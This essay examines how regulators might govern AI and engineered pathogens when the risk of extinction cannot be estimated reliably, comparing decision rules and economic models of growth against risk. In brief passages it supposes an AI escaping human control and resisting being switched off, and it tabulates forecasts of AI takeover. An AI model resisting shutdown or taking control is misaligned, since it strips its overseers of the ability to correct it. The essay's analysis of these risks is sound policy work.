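# Regulating technologies that might cause human extinction when the risk is uncertain

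## Why trial and error fails when the risk is extinction

A few technologies might cause human extinction. Researchers most often name advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and engineered pathogens, which are viruses or bacteria altered to spread more easily or kill more of the people they infect. No one can calculate the risk of extinction from a track record, because there isn't one. Natural history is little help in estimating it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that because nature has not wiped out humanity in the past 10,000 years, humans would almost certainly be the cause of an extinction in the next century.

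Regulators must therefore decide how much development to permit, and how fast, before anyone can reliably say how dangerous the technology is. They may be wrong about the danger, about the firm building the technology, or about the value of research into making it safe. They need to know which rules would still give acceptable results if they are wrong, and how much innovation those rules would prevent.

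### How regulators usually learn

Most regulation proceeds by trial and error. A product reaches the public, it hurts people, investigators find out why, and new rules follow. In 1954, two Comets, the first model of jet airliner in service, broke apart over the Mediterranean within three months. Investigators put a fuselage in a water tank, raised and lowered the pressure until it cracked, and traced the crashes to metal fatigue, and designers built later airliners differently. After decades of such learning, regulators can set very strict standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows at most a 1-in-1-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour, according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*.

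Trial and error requires that people survive a mistake to learn from it, and that the manufacturer can withdraw the product. AI and engineered pathogens can be hard to withdraw even when the harm falls well short of extinction. A virus can keep spreading after the laboratory that made it has closed, and nobody can recall its genetic sequence, or the files that make up a trained AI model, once they are public. An AI system that had escaped human control would presumably also resist being switched off. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) treats all research and deployment as irreversible in its economic model, so the firm or laboratory building the technology can stop but cannot undo what it has already done.

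Smaller accidents might come first, and regulators could learn from them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage. Some of the forecasters expected such events to lead to protective rules before anything far worse happened. That is a reasonable hope, but smaller accidents would help only if they resembled the larger one and came early enough for governments to act.

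A regulator can act before harm occurs. If a laboratory wants to make a flu virus more transmissible in order to study it, the government could refuse a licence before the work begins. It could allow a few experiments, then widen or withdraw permission as results come in. Or it could make the laboratory compensate victims after an outbreak. Koh and Sanguanmoo criticise rules fixed in advance for ignoring what the regulator learns along the way, and rules applied afterwards for relying too heavily on courts and on proof of what happened. Rules applied afterwards also fail if the outbreak kills everyone, because no courts would remain to enforce them.

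AI makes this problem urgent. By late 2026 the strongest systems can work on their own for long stretches, finish programming jobs that would take a professional a day, and do a growing part of the research that produces their successors. When AI speeds up AI research, less time passes between a warning sign and the system it warned about, so a regulator that waits for evidence has less time to use it. The AI Futures Project describes an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies ask the US government to support the tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems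 and catastrophic risk* (Sandle 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favour slowing or stopping frontier development.

### What a quiet year teaches

It is tempting to treat each year without disaster as proof of safety. Two pieces of arithmetic show how weak that proof is.

The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives the example of a hazard rate of 0.01 a month. Over a year, this adds up to 0.12, so the chance of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly less than 12 percent because the risk in later months applies only if no catastrophe has happened earlier.

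Bayes' rule determines how far evidence should shift a belief. The new odds that a claim is true are the old odds multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a technology is dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 9. If it is dangerous, it has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster each month, and if it is safe, it has none. A dangerous technology would get through a year without a disaster 89 percent of the time and a safe one always would, so after one such year the odds fall to 0.89 to 9, a probability of about 9 percent.

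A year without catastrophe therefore lowers the regulator's estimate of the chance that the technology is dangerous only from 10 percent to 9 percent. To reach 5 percent, the regulator would have to wait more than six years, and if the technology were dangerous, the chance of catastrophe during that wait would be about 53 percent. Useful evidence has to come from other sources, such as laboratory tests, near misses or an understanding of how the technology works. Much of it will reach the developer before the regulator.

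### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can block a technology that is safe, or allow one that is dangerous.

Blocking a safe technology also does harm. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, lists faster economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases among the benefits that slower AI development might forgo. Research on dangerous viruses can help people design vaccines. A government can later lift a ban, but that doesn't help patients who died waiting for a treatment, and a ban that is never lifted also causes a permanent loss.

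A regulator that mistakenly bans a safe technology can later lift the ban, but if it allows a technology that causes extinction, no one will be left to correct the mistake. This is a good reason for caution, but it does not determine how much caution is warranted. If any conceivable chance of extinction justified a delay of any length, a regulator could never approve anything.

Expert opinion doesn't justify ignoring either mistake. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers about the long-run effects of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. About 68 percent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 58 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, so many researchers held both views.

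The regulator also chooses how much of a technology to allow, not just whether to allow it. Koh and Sanguanmoo represent technology as a level, which could stand for the amount of research or the extent of deployment. A higher level is better if the technology is safe and worse if it is harmful. The regulator can therefore err by degrees, by stopping a safe technology too early or letting a dangerous one go a little too far.

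### Four things a regulator may not know

Even if a regulator is right, given its evidence, about whether the technology is dangerous, it could still choose a bad rule because it has misjudged something else.

The regulator may not know what the developer will learn. A company sees its own failed experiments and internal tests, so it might discover things the regulator never hears of or, as Koh and Sanguanmoo note, see the same information sooner. An outsider who sees the company continue cannot tell whether it has found good news or nothing at all.

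The regulator may also misjudge what risks the developer is willing to take. Risk aversion is how much expected gain someone will give up to avoid a gamble. A coin toss for $100 or nothing is worth $50 on average. Someone who would take a certain $40 instead gives up $10 to avoid the toss, while someone who would accept no less than $50 has no risk aversion. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the developer is less risk-averse than society. The developer may not bear the harm it causes, may collect an outsized share of the gains, or may be caught in a race. A founder who stands to make billions from success loses no more in an extinction than anybody else. So a developer and a regulator who agree on the odds can still disagree about whether to continue, and the regulator does not know how much less risk-averse the developer is.

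For Gan, the central unknown is safety productivity, meaning how much a given amount of safety research lowers the hazard rate. If, for illustration, safety research halves the hazard every three months, a one-year pause devoted to it would cut the hazard to a sixteenth of its original level. If each halving takes three years, the same pause removes only about a fifth of the hazard, though the public gives up nearly as much. Gan observes that nobody has measured this productivity in units of hazard. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues that current models have made safety research much more productive than it was a few years ago. That is encouraging, but it doesn't give regulators a number to work with.

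### How far the estimates differ

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2022 tournament that brought together specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record on short-range questions. The median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. The two groups had four months and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither materially changed the other's views.

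Individuals disagreed even more widely. Koh and Sanguanmoo, citing the 2023 report on the tournament, write that the 75th percentile estimate of AI's tail risks was about 100 times the 25th, but they don't specify the group or the period. Those two estimates could be 1 in 20 and 1 in 2,000, for example, with half of all answers falling outside that range.

Other estimates come from forecasting groups and individuals. Samotsvety (2022), a group of forecasters with strong records, pooled the views of 11 members. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports the average prediction of users on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. The head of alignment science at Anthropic gave a personal estimate on social media, which Shendruk (2026) criticises in *Stop trusting the extinction math* for having no data behind it. There are fewer published estimates for pathogens. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity*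 (2024) repeats one by the philosopher Toby Ord, but it covers existential catastrophe, which he defines to include some outcomes that people survive.

| Source | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No limit | Median 5% |
| Same survey | Same outcome | Next 100 years | Median 5% |
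| Same survey | Same outcome, because humans cannot control AI | No limit | Median 10% |
| Samotsvety | Misaligned AI takes over, if no other catastrophe comes first | By 2100 | 25% (members ranged from 3% to 91.5%) |
| AI Futures Project | Irreversible AI takeover | A 1.5-year takeoff at full speed | 75% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | Median expert 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
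| Metaculus, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction from any cause | By 2100 | Mean 5% |
| Anthropic researcher, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Next decade | Over 10% |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic | Next 100 years | About 1 in 30 |

Part of this spread arises because the estimates cover different outcomes. A takeover might leave people alive but without control of their future. Killing a tenth of humanity is a much lower threshold than extinction, so the experts in the 2026 survey would presumably give lower figures for extinction alone.

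The periods the estimates cover matter even more. The AI Futures Project's 75 percent, offered "for the sake of example", covers the stretch between AI that fully automates programming and AI that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Spread evenly over 18 months, it implies a hazard of about 0.077 a month. Samotsvety's 25 percent, spread evenly from 2022 to 2100, implies about 0.0003 a month, some 250 times less. Yet one person could hold both views. If they thought a full-speed takeoff had a one-in-three chance of happening this century and, if it happened, a three-in-four chance of going wrong, they would arrive at 25 percent.

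Much disagreement remains after these corrections, and some of it comes from the way people answer such questions. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median estimate was higher for disaster through loss of control than for disaster from AI advances of any kind, although the broader event must be at least as likely. Different respondents saw the two wordings, so no individual contradicted themselves, but a group with settled views should not produce that result. Grace and colleagues also cite a related experiment in which college graduates' answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked.

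The survey's median estimate of 5 percent seems to be a fair reflection of what AI researchers would say. Only 15 percent of the researchers contacted took part, and critics have wondered whether the worried ones were more likely to reply. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace answers that respondents who had thought little about the social impact of such systems gave the same median. This does not settle whether researchers are in a position to know the risk, or whether policy should rest on such figures.

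The median also doesn't show how much those researchers disagree. On the survey's broadest question, the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent, according to Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. Kauk asked 241 AI models the same question and got a median of 10 percent with little variation, but warns that the models are probably repeating what people have written, including published polls. The researchers themselves face deep uncertainty, meaning that they cannot agree on the probabilities or on how to model the risk.

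## Choosing a rule without a reliable probability of disaster

A regulator has to choose a policy even when experts disagree this widely about the danger. Leaving a technology unregulated is also a policy, and it exposes people to whatever risk the technology carries. Decision theorists have devised several rules for choosing, some of which use no probabilities. Different rules can lead to different policies from the same facts.

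Suppose a regulator can leave a new technology unlimited, ban it, or set an adaptive limit, which is a hard cap on development that the regulator raises or lowers as evidence arrives. The technology will turn out to be either safe or dangerous. The table gives invented payoffs for each policy in each case, in arbitrary units of benefit to society. It also gives each policy's regret, which is how much lower its payoff is than that of the best policy for that case.

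| Policy | Payoff if safe | Payoff if dangerous | Regret if safe | Regret if dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100 | −1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Adaptive limit | 70 | −50 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

### Four ways to choose

Economists usually start with expected value. The regulator multiplies each payoff by its probability, adds the results for each policy and chooses the policy with the highest total. If p is the probability that the technology is dangerous, the totals are:

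- No limit: 100(1 − p) − 1,000p = 100 − 1,100p
- Adaptive limit: 70(1 − p) − 50p = 70 − 120p
- Ban: 0

Setting no limit gives the highest total when p is below about 3 percent, the adaptive limit does when p is between about 3 and 58 percent, and the ban does when p is higher. The regulator therefore needs to know only which of these ranges p falls in, not its exact value. Even the range is hard to determine for AI, because the published estimates, which cover different outcomes and periods, fall in all three.

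Maximin uses no probabilities. The regulator finds the worst payoff of each policy and chooses the policy whose worst payoff is highest. The worst payoffs here are −1,000, −50 and 0, so maximin selects the ban, which guarantees a payoff of at least 0. Because maximin depends only on the worst payoffs, it would still select the ban if the technology, when safe, were worth 100 million instead of 100.

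Minimax regret also needs no probabilities, but it counts lost benefits as well as harm. The regret of policy a in situation s is the best payoff available in s minus the payoff of a in s, u(a, s). The regulator chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is the adaptive limit, whose largest regret is 50, compared with 100 for the ban and 1,000 for no limit.

One weakness of this method is that adding an option the regulator would reject can change the choice among the others. Suppose the regulator could also pay for an emergency defence programme, worth 60 if the technology is dangerous and −200 if it is safe. The programme's largest regret is 300, so the regulator would reject it. But the best payoff in the dangerous case is now 60, which raises the adaptive limit's largest regret to 110. The ban's largest regret is still 100, so the regulator switches to the ban.

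Robust decision making replaces the two fixed possibilities with a large number of simulated futures. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, developed it after arguments over whether military simulations could predict wars. Lempert (2025) writes in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that its purpose is to produce better decisions, not better predictions. Analysts and the people affected first agree on the goals, the available policies and the uncertain factors. The analysts run each policy through a model many times under different assumptions and look for what the failures have in common. They then redesign the policy to deal with those failures and test it again. They want a robust rule, one that gives acceptable results across all the possibilities the regulator cannot exclude, even if it is not the best for any one of them.

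An early application compared carbon taxes with subsidies for low-carbon technology. The researchers chose 1,611 combinations of values for the model's 30 uncertain inputs. All of them reproduced the economic record from 1950 to 2000, but their projected emissions for the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. Using taxes and subsidies together proved robust.

The regulator in the example could run a very small version of this test by hand. Suppose the probability of danger might be 1, 10, 30 or 60 percent, and the harm a dangerous technology does despite the adaptive limit might be 50, 200 or 500, which gives 12 possible futures. A policy is acceptable in a future if its expected value is within 25 of the best policy's. The adaptive limit is acceptable in nine futures, the ban in six and having no limit in four. In all three futures where the adaptive limit fails, danger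 is at least 30 percent likely and the harm despite the limit is at least 200, so the regulator might next try a limit that tightens sooner.

The count depends on the tolerance. With a tolerance of 20 instead of 25, the adaptive limit and the ban tie at six. The count also requires a model that covers the futures that matter. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* describes existing scenario models as "much more illustrative than comprehensive", so an AI equivalent of the climate study would be hard to trust for now.

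### When extinction counts for far more

In the example, the loss from a dangerous technology is only ten times the gain from a safe one. That ratio might be realistic for a bad industrial accident, but extinction is presumably far worse. Suppose the loss with no limit is 1,000,000 instead of 1,000.

The result now depends on how well the adaptive limit works. If it always stops the technology in time, its payoff in the dangerous case stays at −50. Minimax regret still selects it, and its expected value is higher than that of having no limit if the probability of danger exceeds about 1 in 33,000. But if the limit lets through 5 percent of the harm, as it did in the original numbers, its payoff falls to −50,000. Minimax regret then selects the ban, and expected value does too unless the probability of danger is below about 0.14 percent. Maximin selects the ban in both cases.

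A regulator who favours an adaptive limit over a ban has to be very confident that the limit will hold, because even a small chance of failure matters a great deal at these stakes. If a cap that normally limits the loss to 50 had a 1-in-20,000 chance of failing to prevent extinction, its expected loss in the dangerous case would double to 100, which is the ban's largest regret.

### The case for precaution

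Maximin is one way to make the precautionary principle precise. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, reduces most versions of the principle to the idea that governments should act aggressively against extreme threats even when nobody knows how likely they are.

Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, defends a narrower position. Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, exists when people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. Sunstein starts from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought maximin reasonable when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little for gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcome of the alternatives. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gives an example in which option A will either pay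 you $100 or get you shot, and option B will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you had no idea of the odds, B would be the sensible choice. Gardiner would apply the rule only to realistic threats.

Few regulatory choices are that easy. Sunstein accepts that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean giving up extraordinary gains in money, health and safety, so the condition of caring little about gains is not met. He therefore asks how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. Suppose a new technology might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or might lose $10 million. Maximin would require a ban, even though a country can easily absorb a loss of $10 million. Sunstein thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when the worst case is catastrophic and waiting to learn more would be imprudent,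 even if some of those measures turn out to be unnecessary.

Regulators can make these comparisons without probabilities if they can say roughly how much worse one outcome is than another. In the original example, moving from the adaptive limit to a ban would avoid a possible loss of 50 and give up a possible gain of 70, so Sunstein's reasoning does not obviously favour the ban. His reasoning would clearly favour the ban if the possible loss under the limit were 50,000.

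Some economists deny that Knightian uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman argued that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, because their choices imply one. Phillips-Robins applies this to officials, arguing that anyone who allows a technology is in effect betting that it is safe enough, so it is better to state the probability and try to improve the estimate. Sunstein replies that his two Labradors' choices also imply probabilities, but that this does not make those probabilities a sound basis for action.

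Both have a point. Judged by expected value, an official who sets no limit on the technology in the example is betting that the probability of danger is below 3 percent, and the public would benefit from hearing the official say so. But the official may have no grounds for that belief. Sunstein also concedes that complete ignorance is rare, and that regulators can often at least put bounds on a probability. In the example, bounds as wide as 5 and 50 percent would be enough to justify the adaptive limit, which has the highest expected value throughout that range.

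### Where precaution runs into trouble

Precaution can itself create risks. Phillips-Robins notes that research on new pathogens might stop the next pandemic or cause it, and that AI might cure the worst diseases or destroy humanity. A principle that forbids taking any catastrophic risk would therefore forbid both doing the research and banning it.

Precaution also costs money. Sunstein imagines a society facing perhaps 1,000 potentially catastrophic hazards of unknown probability, and as many others that would be bad or extremely bad, some of them 90 percent likely. If it followed maximin, it might spend everything on the first potential catastrophe and have nothing left for the rest. This objection is strong against maximin but weaker against minimax regret, which counts the benefits that precaution gives up.

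Worst cases are also easy to invent. Some scientists once suggested that particle accelerators might create a "strangelet", a structure of quarks that could collapse the Earth into a hyperdense sphere. Under maximin, that suggestion alone could justify banning accelerators. Gardiner would exclude the scenario as unrealistic, but Phillips-Robins objects that deciding whether a scenario is realistic requires estimating its probability, and that a regulator who has an estimate might as well use it in a cost-benefit analysis.

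I doubt the objection goes that far.

Someone can judge a strangelet disaster far-fetched and a leak from a pathogen laboratory credible without knowing whether the chance of a leak is 1 percent or 10 percent. Expected-value calculations can also be abused to justify action against far-fetched risks. The legal scholar Richard Posner estimated the cost of extinction at no less than $600 trillion. On that estimate, removing a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is worth $600 million, and anyone can propose a higher estimate. Phillips-Robins suggests giving claims less credence the more extravagant they are, and requiring officials to support such numbers with a plausible argument in words.

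Maximin can also fail to identify a best policy. No policy rules out a deadly pandemic, so every option has the same worst case and maximin cannot rank them. It selects the ban in the example only because the example assumes that a ban works perfectly. If a secret laboratory might build the dangerous technology even if it were illegal, all three policies would have a worst payoff of −1,000. The regulator would then have to compare how much each policy reduces the risk, which maximin does not measure.

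### Fat tails and the dismal theorem

Cost-benefit analysis is also hard to apply to catastrophes, because the result can depend almost entirely on the most extreme outcomes. The economist Martin Weitzman made this argument about climate change. As Phillips-Robins explains it, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change put a 90 percent chance on warming of two to five degrees if carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubles, which leaves about 5 percent for anything hotter. Nobody knows whether the probabilities follow a normal distribution, the bell curve that describes people's heights, or a fat-tailed one, in which extremes are much more common. With a normal distribution, there is little chance of more than about six degrees of warming, while with a fat-tailed one, the chance of more than ten degrees is over 1 percent.

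Weitzman's "dismal theorem" holds that if the probability distribution has a fat enough tail, and society is risk-averse in the way economists usually assume, the expected loss is infinite. In a simplified example, let welfare be −1/c, where c is consumption as a share of today's, so each halving of consumption doubles the loss. Suppose consumption has a 1/2 chance of falling to a half, a 1/4 chance of falling to a quarter, a 1/8 chance of falling to an eighth, and so on. Expected welfare is then (1/2 × −2) + (1/4 × −4) + (1/8 × −8) and so on. Every term equals −1 and the terms never end, so the total is minus infinity. If the probabilities were instead 3/4, 3/16, 3/64 and so on, each a quarter of the one before, the terms would shrink and the total would be −3.

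An infinite expected loss would imply that society should spend almost everything it has to reduce the risk. The main reply is that the loss cannot be infinite, because extinction sets a lower limit on welfare and people accept some risk of death in exchange for other things they value. In the simplified example, the expected total is −11 if the lower limit is about −1,000, and −21 if it is about −1 million. With a fatter tail, the limit would matter much more.

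Phillips-Robins accepts this reply but points out that the result depends heavily on where the analyst puts the floor, which is somewhat arbitrary. The regulator moved from an adaptive limit to a ban because of a similar choice about how large a loss to assign to extinction. An agency would do better to publish results for several floors and several tails than a single figure.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

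The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of extinction risk from AI. A government that restricts people's freedom must justify doing so, and in their view these estimates are not an adequate justification. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but there are no such records for human extinction, which has never happened. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids using the frequency of small ones and the physics of impacts, but no comparable theory exists for AI, so forecasters have only their own judgement to rely on.

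A forecaster's good track record is little help in judging their estimates of very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they forecast, except that one never reports less than 1 percent. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet showing reliably that the other forecaster was better would take on the order of 100 million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and a trillion under another.

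*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at Metaculus, replies that probabilities make forecasters accountable, because the public can see who predicts AI progress accurately. That is true of forecasts that can be checked soon, which Narayanan and Kapoor already consider useful. But accuracy in predicting test scores doesn't show that a forecaster is good at predicting extinction.

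Tokson (2024) offers a better reply in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* by breaking the risk into parts that do have precedents. Machines already outperform people at many narrow tasks, AI systems have already behaved in ways their designers did not want, and humans have driven many less capable species to extinction. Multiplying the probabilities of the parts gives an estimate of the whole. But if each of three parts could be anywhere from 10 to 90 percent, the product could range from 0.1 to 73 percent. The precedents make the threat credible enough to pass Gardiner's test, but they don't establish its probability. Simulations don't yet provide a reliable estimate either, if the models are as limited as *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* suggests.

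Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which they think are likely to increase the risk. They prefer policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. Unreliable probabilities are a good reason to want policies that suit a range of estimates, but not to rule out restrictions. In the worked example, having no limit has the highest expected value only if the probability of danger is below 3 percent, and someone who distrusts every estimate cannot be confident that it is. A reader commenting on the essay similarly asked how anyone can be sure that restrictions would increase such an uncertain risk, and whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high.

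Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions because they hold that the state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This political principle does not follow from the uncertainty, and Tokson objects that it would invalidate a great many existing laws. The demand that a policy help even when the risk is negligible would also rule out the adaptive limit, which means losing 30 if the technology is safe. A regulator could reasonably accept that loss to avoid losing a further 950 if it is dangerous, much as people buy fire insurance for houses that never burn.

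### What official guidance tells agencies to do

Robinson writes in *Guidance Is Not Enough* that US federal agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations since 1993. The White House's Office of Management and Budget tells them how in Circular A-4. In 2022 Phillips-Robins observed that no public regulatory assessment had tried to estimate the value of preventing bioterrorism or regulating hostile AI, and proposed amending the circular so that agencies would quantify catastrophic risks as far as possible and also justify their policies in words. A separate executive order would require agencies to report each year on the catastrophic risks relevant to their work.

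The budget office published a draft revision of the circular in April 2023. A footnote encouraged analysts to consider whether a regulation involving a catastrophic risk might impose costs on future generations. Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier (2023), in *LawAI's thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis*, welcomed the footnote but wanted the circular to explicitly cover catastrophic threats of very low probability, set a minimum period for agencies to look ahead, and give fuller guidance on irreversible outcomes. They also recommended a discount rate of zero for irreversible effects, so that such a harm in the distant future would count as much as the same harm today.

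Winter and colleagues praised Britain for including the chance of catastrophe in its discount rate. This seems an odd model to follow, because a greater chance of catastrophe raises the rate, which makes future benefits count for less. The adjustment also doesn't count preventing the catastrophe as a benefit of a policy.

The budget office completed the revision in November 2023, but it lasted little more than a year. The White House's executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (January 31, 2025) directed the office to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version. The order also tells agencies to identify at least ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they propose a new one, with exceptions that include national security. The Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* argues that the administration has in effect replaced the test of benefits against costs with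 a narrower comparison of costs and cost savings. A limit on a dangerous technology would do badly in such a comparison, which would count the limit's costs but not the disaster it might prevent.

The White House still requires cost-benefit analysis, though *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck, November 2026) describes a proposal to exempt tax and transfer rules. The reinstated 2003 circular, which Sunstein quotes, suggests that an agency short of data might consider deferring its decision until it has studied the matter further, but warns that delay also has costs. When a technology might cause extinction, deferring a rule lets development continue without one while the agency studies the danger.

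## How much economic growth a lower risk of extinction is worth

Limiting a dangerous technology usually reduces economic growth, so regulators have to decide how much growth a given reduction in risk is worth. Economists have tried to work this out for AI, which might make people far richer or cause human extinction.

### How long to run a risky technology

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) starts with a simple model. Society runs an advanced AI for T years, during which consumption per person grows at a rate g and extinction has a hazard rate d. The chance of survival is e^(−dT). Consumption rises from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT) and stays there if humanity survives. Society chooses T to maximise e^(−dT) × u(c), where u(c) is utility, the well-being a person gets from a year of consuming c, and being dead counts as zero.

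Running the AI slightly longer gains g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one more dollar, and loses d × u(c). Society should stop when the gain equals the loss, which happens when:

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/d

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 in the United States today. Official calculations value a typical 40-year-old's life at about $10 million. That person has perhaps 40 years left, so each year is worth about $250,000, or roughly 6 times average annual consumption of about $40,000. The value rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more.

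With g at 10 percent and d at 1 percent, g/d is 10, so society should run the AI until the value of a year of life has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on risk aversion. With logarithmic utility (a risk-aversion coefficient of 1), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. The value of a year of life is then 6 + ln(c/c₀), which reaches 10 when consumption is 55 times today's. That takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent.

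With a coefficient of 2, and c measured as a multiple of today's consumption, utility is 7 − 1/c and the value of a year of life is 7c − 1. That value reaches 10 when c is 11/7, or about 1.57. Society should therefore stop after 4.5 years, having accepted a 4 percent chance of extinction. With a coefficient of 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, having accepted a 2 percent chance.

If the hazard is 2 percent a year instead of 1, g/d is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should not run the AI at all, even with log utility. The cutoff is a hazard of about 1.7 percent a year. Jones made up the values of 1 and 2 percent for illustration. The AI Futures Project's takeoff example implies a hazard far above the cutoff, and Samotsvety's forecast implies one well below it.

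### Why risk aversion matters so much

With a coefficient of 2, utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7, however rich people become. Unlimited wealth would raise the value of being alive by a sixth, while extinction would eliminate it. With log utility there is no upper limit, and a 55-fold rise in consumption raises that value by two-thirds.

Jones makes the same point with a second model, in which adopting AI is a single gamble. It either kills everyone at once or permanently raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year. With a coefficient of relative risk aversion close to 1, society should accept an extinction risk of up to 35 percent. With a coefficient of 2, the limit is 4.9 percent, and it would be only 7.1 percent even if AI delivered infinite consumption immediately.

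Jones finds log utility unappealing here because it would justify any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. *The Economics of p(doom)*, by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, also favours a coefficient above 1, which is what most studies of individual behaviour find. But those studies concern choices such as how much to save or work, and nobody has observed people choosing between wealth and the survival of humanity. A regulator should therefore look for a rule that works under either assumption.

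People would also disagree about the gamble because they have different incomes. With a coefficient of 2, someone who consumes half the US average values a year of life at only 2.5 years of consumption. They would accept a hazard of up to 4 percent a year for 10 percent growth, more than twice what the average American would accept. A rule that suits rich countries could therefore look much too strict to people in poor ones.

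### If AI also helps people live longer

An AI that could speed up growth this much might also cure cancer and heart disease. Jones considers the case where it cuts the death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the largest one-time risk of extinction that society should accept.

| Risk-aversion coefficient | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
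|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Longer lives don't lose their value as people get richer, so with a coefficient of 2 or 3 they matter far more than growth. At a coefficient of 2, halving the death rate would justify an extinction risk of about 26 percent, even with no extra growth.

These limits come from a choice between adopting AI now and never adopting it, so they don't show that we should rush ahead. Jones notes that waiting may be best while the risk can still be lowered. On the same assumptions, delaying AI by one year reduces welfare as much as a one-time extinction risk of 0.2 percent with a coefficient of 2, or 0.7 percent with log utility. If AI would also halve the death rate, the figures rise to 0.6 and 1.1 percent. A one-year delay that cut the risk by 1.2 percentage points would be worth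 it in all four cases.

### A much stricter answer

*The Economics of p(doom)* divides the future into several scenarios. AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people may or may not arrive. If it does, it may or may not take over the most important decisions. If it takes over, its goals may conflict with human welfare from the start, or they may suit people at first and go wrong later because the AI cannot correct them. With p₁ to p₄ as the probabilities of arrival, takeover, misaligned goals and uncorrectable goals, the chance of disaster is:

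p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If each is 50 percent, the total is 19 percent. Disaster here includes both extinction and people permanently losing control of their future. The AI might not care about people, or its goals might leave out something people need, such as breathable air, or include something that kills them. Rapid growth might have side effects that build up until they are lethal. The AI might also stop working after everyone depends on it.

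Growth is 1.75 percent a year without a takeover and perhaps 30 percent with one, if all goes well. Growiec and Prettner's preferred case uses a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.5 and discounts future well-being by 3 percent a year. In that case, society should accept an immediate extinction risk only if it is below 0.28 percent, and certain extinction only if it comes at least 196 years after the takeover. If the hazard keeps rising in step with the logarithm of consumption, society should never go ahead with the takeover.

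The 0.28 percent looks far too low. It implies that a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with Jones's 6. The value is so much higher because Growiec and Prettner's figures imply that life is worth living until consumption falls to about 1/47,000 of today's level. With Jones's value and everything else in their case unchanged, the acceptable risk would be about 16 percent.

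### How much to spend on safety

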